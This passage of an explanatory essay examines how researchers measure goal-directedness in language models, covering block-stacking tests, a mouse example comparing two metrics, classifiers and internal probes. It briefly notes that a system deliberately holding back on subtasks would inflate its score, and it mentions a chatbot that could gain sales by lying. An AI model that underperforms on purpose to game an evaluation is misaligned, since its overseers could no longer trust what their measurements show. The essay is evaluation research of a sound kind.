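| Information gathering | Build the tallest tower from two blocks of unknown height | Estimating a block's height |
| Cognitive effort | Divide blocks of known height into two towers, as equal as possible | Listing the possible divisions, calculating their heights, picking the best |
| Plan and execute | Choose those two towers and build them | The same three, and building towers to order |
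| Combined | Do the same with blocks of unknown height | All five |

For the first task, the simulation uses the errors the model made when it was asked only to estimate the height of one block. For each block, it draws one of these errors at random and adds it to the block's true height. It then picks the two blocks with the largest resulting heights and records the true height of the tower they make. The average over 10,000 repetitions is the estimate of what the model could achieve.

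The researchers tested eight models from Google DeepMind, OpenAI and Anthropic in March and April 2025. They ran each with 30 random seeds on every task and subtask, using three, four and five blocks. Every model measured each block fewer times when it had to build something afterwards than when it only had to report a height. In one run, Gemini 1.5 Pro measured five blocks once each and wrote that it should probably measure them again, but it did not, and it built a poor pair of towers. Claude 3.7 Sonnet and Gemini 2.0 Flash scored highest, but even they seemed to fall slightly short of 1 on the information gathering and combined tasks.

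A model's GD did not always match its success at the task. No model did the plan-and-execute task perfectly, though random actions sometimes replaced the model's own and passages from Wikipedia interrupted the task. Claude 3.7 Sonnet and Gemini 2.0 Flash had very high GD there because they built towers about as well within the task as they did when directly told to build them. GPT-4 Turbo and GPT-4o built towers almost perfectly when directly told to, but did no better than the other models on the whole task, so their GD was lower.

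Models often do worse in long conversations, which might have explained the results. To check, the researchers led the Gemini models through the parts one at a time within a single conversation. The models generally did better this way than when they managed the whole task themselves, so the length of the conversation was not the main cause.

Gemini 2.0 Flash built better towers on the information gathering task when the researchers told it to "really go for it", and worse ones when they told it that its answer didn't matter. But even with encouragement, its towers were far worse than its measuring ability would have allowed.

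### What a low or high score can hide

GD is only as accurate as the estimate of capability. A model that measures every block exactly once, whether or not it has to build anything afterwards, makes the same errors in both settings and gets a GD of 1, the same score as a model that is unable to do better. Everitt, Gârbacea and colleagues assume that a short task requires less motivation than a long one, so that models come closer to their best on the parts. The drop in measurements supports this assumption for the models they tested. A system that deliberately held back on the parts would get too high a score.

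A low score can also have more than one explanation. A model may not realise how the parts fit together, although, judging by the researchers' logs, these models nearly always seem to have done so, sometimes after a hint. It may also have other goals. Developers often train models to keep their answers short, which conflicts with measuring a block ten times. A chatbot that could sell more by lying, but doesn't, has a GD below 1 for sales. Most people would call that restraint and would not want its developer to train the score up to 1.

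Psychologists can't directly observe a trait such as conscientiousness, so they have long had to ask whether a test measures what its name suggests. *Measuring what Matters* (2025), a paper on language model benchmarks, applies this idea, called construct validity, to AI. Results on a valid test should predict future performance and correlate with results on tests of similar things, but not with results on tests of different things.

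GD has some support on the first point. The models ranked in roughly the same order on all four tasks. The order was also similar on two further tests of how often a model measured a single block and how persistently it rebuilt a tower that kept falling down, though some of the Gemini models were out of order. However, all of these tests use blocks, and three of the four main tasks share most of their parts, so some agreement was expected. On the second point, ranking the models by task success gave a noticeably different order from ranking them by GD.

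The researchers did not test whether GD is predictive. They wrote that someone should ideally measure GD on hundreds of tasks in tens of domains, to establish it as a "robust construct with predictive power", and left this to future work. They also left out reasoning models because these kept inventing the environment's replies. Most leading models now reason before they answer, so the 2025 scores may not apply well to them.

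### Two mice

MEG can rank two systems in the opposite order from GD. Suppose two mice each choose between left and right, and get 1 unit of utility for reaching the cheese and −1 for missing it. The first mouse smells the cheese on the correct side 60 per cent of the time and always goes to the side where it smells the cheese. The second always sees where the cheese is but goes to it only 80 per cent of the time. A mouse that chose at random would average 0.

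| | Mouse with a poor nose | Mouse with good eyes |
|---|---|---|
| Average utility | 0.2 | 0.6 |
| Best possible with its senses | 0.2 | 1 |
| GD | 1 | 0.6 |
| MEG, if the input is the cheese's position | 0.02 | 0.19 |
| MEG, if the input is what the mouse senses | 0.69 | 0.19 |

The first mouse does everything it can, so its GD is higher. But if the modeller uses the cheese's position as the input to each mouse's decision, the first mouse looks almost random and its MEG is lower. Using the smell as the input instead raises the first mouse's MEG to the maximum, and the two measures then agree.

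For a single choice like this one, GD and MEG are almost the same measure once the inputs are right. If a mouse takes the better option with probability p, its GD is 2p − 1 and its MEG is log 2 + p log p + (1 − p) log(1 − p). Both keep rising as p goes from one half to 1, so each can be calculated from the other.

GD and MEG still differ in three ways. A mouse that sees the cheese and avoids it 80 per cent of the time has a GD of −0.6, but its MEG is still 0.19. If the mouse with good eyes makes ten such choices in a row, its MEG rises to 1.9, while its GD stays at 0.6. The third difference matters most for language models. There are 15 ways to divide five blocks into two towers, and a model might be able to think of only three. It already has the block heights, so no change of input can account for its poor choice of towers, and its MEG will be low, although its GD could still be 1.

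GD also depends on how the researcher chooses to test capabilities. To find out whether the second mouse sees perfectly, she might train it to press a lever on the side where the cheese is. If it pressed the correct lever only 80 per cent of the time, the best average within its capabilities would be 0.6, and its GD would be 1. A different eyesight test might have given a different result. MEG similarly depends on which inputs the researcher chooses to include.

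### One concept or two?

In the 1940s, Carnap faced a similar disagreement about probability. Some writers took it to be the degree to which evidence supports a hypothesis, and others took it to be the long-run frequency of an event. Carnap thought the controversy was futile because the two sides were describing different concepts, both of which science needs. For example, it can be true both that a bent coin lands heads 60 per cent of the time and that the evidence of someone who knows nothing about the bend supports heads only to degree one half.

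We could say the same about the mice. MEG would then replace the everyday idea that a system's behaviour makes sense in light of a goal, and GD would replace a different everyday idea, that a system is trying hard. Arguing about which mouse is really more goal-directed would be as futile as arguing about which number is the coin's real probability.

The comparison is imperfect, because the disagreement about these two mice disappears when the modeller corrects an input, whereas no similar correction turns a frequency into a degree of support. The mouse that avoids cheese is better evidence that there are two concepts, because knowing where the cheese is helps us predict its behaviour even though it is not trying to get the cheese.

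Even if there are two concepts, researchers may not have found the right ones. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Supplement to Rudolf Carnap* quotes David Lewis, who thought that Carnap "did well to distinguish two concepts of probability" but had not chosen quite the right two. Lewis preferred degree of belief to degree of confirmation, and chance to long-run frequency. GD may need a similar correction, since a lazy chatbot and one that refuses to lie receive the same GD score, even though they would behave very differently if offered a dishonest shortcut.

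### Training a classifier to recognise goals

Designing subtasks takes a lot of work, and many tasks do not divide neatly. Xu and Rivera hoped that a classifier could learn to recognise goal-directedness instead. In their small random environments, the best indicator was how rarely a policy stayed where it was.

They then tried a simulated taxi with 500 possible states and six actions. They trained policies on random rewards, trained classifiers on those policies, and tested the classifiers on taxis that had learned to collect and deliver passengers. They made some of these taxis incoherent by changing the action each took in 70 to 80 states, so that it got stuck in loops. The classifiers gave the incoherent taxis about the same scores as the working ones.

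Two further changes suggest why. When Xu and Rivera replaced about half of the actions that kept a taxi still with actions that moved it, its score rose above the original taxi's. When they changed every action but kept each taxi still in the same states as before, the score did not change. They concluded that the classifiers were probably measuring how often a taxi stayed still. Counting delivered passengers would have exposed the damage, so in this test the new measure did worse than plain task success.

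In their last experiment, they trained copies of the language model LLaMA-2-7B on solved maths problems. Some copies were trained on every token (a word or part of a word), and others on only one or ten random tokens per solution. Training on few tokens was meant to resemble rewarding a system in only a few states, which should favour planning ahead. A classifier that had learned to tell these copies apart by their internal activity could also sort copies trained on a different set of problems. It placed the ten-token copies between the one-token copies and those trained on every token.

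The classifier had therefore found a consistent sign of how the models were trained. But Xu and Rivera did not show that the one-token copies planned further ahead or pursued anything more persistently. Until someone connects the score to behaviour, it can only be used to predict the training method.

### Looking for goals in the weights

In *Goal-Directedness is in the Eye of the Beholder*, Nina Rajcic and Anders Søgaard argue that what such classifiers are meant to detect need not be there. They trained up to 1,000 small linear networks, each on one of two tasks. Each task was to sort points into two groups, and the groups' locations differed between tasks. They then gave each network's raw weights to another classifier, which had to identify the task the network had learned. It did no better than chance, and neither did a non-linear classifier. Rajcic and Søgaard conclude that goals are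 not directly encoded in weights, because different networks can implement the same goal in very different ways.

A network with two weights shows how this can happen. It multiplies its input by a and then by b, so only the product ab affects its output. Suppose one task requires multiplying by 6 and the other by −6.

| Task | a | b | Product |
|---|---|---|---|
| Multiply by 6 | 2 | 3 | 6 |
| Multiply by 6 | −2 | −3 | 6 |
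| Multiply by −6 | 2 | −3 | −6 |
| Multiply by −6 | −2 | 3 | −6 |

Neither weight identifies the task by itself, and no weighted sum of the two separates the first pair of networks from the second, but the product of the weights does identify the task. The weights of larger networks also determine everything those networks do, so running each of the 1,000 networks on a few points could have identified its task. The raw weights therefore contain this information, and the experiment shows only that it is hard to extract.

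These networks are also an odd choice for studying goals, because they sort points but take no actions. The experiment therefore tested whether a classifier could recognise a training task. Someone optimistic about probes could accept the result and still expect to find goals in a system that acts.

Rajcic and Søgaard have another objection that better probes would not remove. A mouse may have learned to find cheese by looking for something yellow. A perfect probe of its brain would find "yellow", but whether the mouse is searching for cheese depends partly on what else is yellow where it lives. A researcher would still have to know about the mouse's surroundings to interpret the probe.

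### Maps and plans inside a language model

Probing a single network avoids the problem of different implementations, because the same weights process every input. Arghal and colleagues did this with GPT-OSS-20B, the model that navigated grids described in text. Like the designers of GD, they wanted to separate mistakes from a lack of purpose. A model that moves away from the goal may believe the goal is in that direction. So they tried to find out what the model believed, then checked whether its moves made sense given those beliefs.

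They chose grids that the model could see in full. When they hid the distant squares, even the much stronger GPT-5.1-Thinking retraced its steps and walked towards known dead ends, and they could not easily tell whether it lacked ability or purpose.

Their probes used the model's internal activity just before it began to reason to classify each square of the grid as the agent, the goal, a wall or open space. The best probe was right about 70 per cent of the time. The positions it rated most likely for the agent and the goal were on average less than two squares from the true ones, even on 15 by 15 grids. A linear probe did much worse, which suggests that the model doesn't store the map in a simple form.

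The researchers then worked out the best moves on each decoded map, which was meant to show how the model represented the grid. Averaged over the five grid sizes, 82.5 per cent of the model's moves were optimal on the decoded map, compared with 86.9 per cent on the real grid. Assuming that the model represented the grid correctly was therefore a better way to predict its next move than using the probe.

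The decoded maps might still explain the model's mistakes. Of the moves that were wrong on the real grid, 58 per cent on average were right on the decoded map. By comparison, a given move would be right on an unrelated map between a quarter and a half of the time, because usually one or two of the four possible moves are optimal. The decoded maps accounted for 88 per cent of mistakes on grids with few walls, which is well above that range, but only 37 per cent in mazes, which is within it.

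Arghal and colleagues also compared each move with several likely positions of the agent and the goal, instead of only the most likely ones. The decoded maps then fitted the moves better than the real grid did. This is weaker evidence than it seems, because considering more positions can make more moves count as correct, and with enough positions almost any move would.

A second kind of probe predicted the model's next ten moves at once. It got the first move right 41.5 per cent of the time using activity from before the model reasoned, and 66.5 per cent using activity from after the reasoning, compared with 25 per cent for random guessing. The earlier activity was more useful for longer plans. With it, the probe predicted all of the first five moves correctly in 7.3 per cent of cases, compared with 0.1 per cent for random guessing.

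Random guessing is a weak baseline because paths often continue in a straight line. If one path in five began with five moves in the same direction, someone who picked a direction at random and repeated it would get all five moves right 5 per cent of the time. The model probably represents something about its route, but the comparison with chance exaggerates how much of a plan the probe has found.

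Probes can read a map from a model's activity even if the model does not use that map. To test whether the model used it, the researchers replaced some of the activity with the model's activity on a grid where the agent or the goal was somewhere else. Changing a single layer at the points where the probes had read the map did not affect the model's moves. The moves changed only when the researchers altered every layer at once, and only at certain points in the text.

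*Goal Encoding in LLMs* (2026) had more success with a model that writes code. It identifies "goal heads", components that carry information about the model's progress, which helps select the next operation. Transferring this information between runs could change what the model did next. The tasks were simple, and the prompt spelled out every step, so the model did not have to form a goal of its own. Still, the result fits a finding, cited by Rajcic and Søgaard, that brain cells in real mice tracked progress through a task without needing to represent a particular goal.

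### The useless key

The most surprising result in the grid experiments, the model's attraction to a useless key, required no probes. When the grid had a key but no door, the model still reached the goal in 98.9 per cent of runs, but most of its non-optimal moves went towards the key. This attraction could not have been detected from the success rate alone. Arghal and colleagues suggest that the model had learned from games to associate keys with progress.

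The map probes could not have predicted this, because they had no category for keys. GD might have missed it too. In the grid with two equally short paths, the model succeeded in 71.4 per cent of runs when one path had a key on it and 75.5 per cent when neither did. If we treat the second figure as the model's capability and assume that random moves never succeed, its GD is 71.4 ÷ 75.5 = 0.95. That looks like nearly full effort, and with about 100 runs of each kind the shortfall may be due to chance, even though the model collected the key about two thirds of the time. The pull towards keys barely affected success here, but it could do great harm in a building where keys were dangerous to touch.

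Counting how often the model moves towards the key is a simple measure, but unlike the success rate and GD, it gives a reason to expect trouble in that building. Its weakness is that the researchers had to think of keys first, and the same model may be drawn to other objects that nobody has put in a maze.

### A prediction that GD could make

On the task where researchers measure it, GD cannot add anything to task success. Rearranging the formula gives:

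average performance = random average + GD × (best average within its capabilities − random average)

A model's GD score is just the value that makes the two sides of the formula equal. It is useful only if it stays roughly the same on other tasks, as the block-stacking results suggest it does. A researcher could then measure GD on one task, test the parts of a new task separately, and use the formula to predict how well the model will do on the whole task.

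Suppose two models both average 16 points on an old task, where random actions average 10. The first could have averaged 20, so its GD is 0.6. The second could not have done better than 16, so its GD is 1. On a new task, random actions again average 10, and tests of the parts suggest that both models could average 20.

| Basis for the prediction | First model | Second model |
|---|---|---|
| Success on the old task | Same as the second | Same as the first |
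| Ability on the parts of the new task | 20 | 20 |
| Ability on the parts, and GD from the old task | 16 | 20 |

Only the last row predicts a difference between the models. A fair test would use many pairs of models and new tasks unrelated to blocks. It would also compare GD with a simpler metric, such as how many times each model measures a block before answering. That count ordered the 2025 models in much the same way as GD and takes far less work to obtain.
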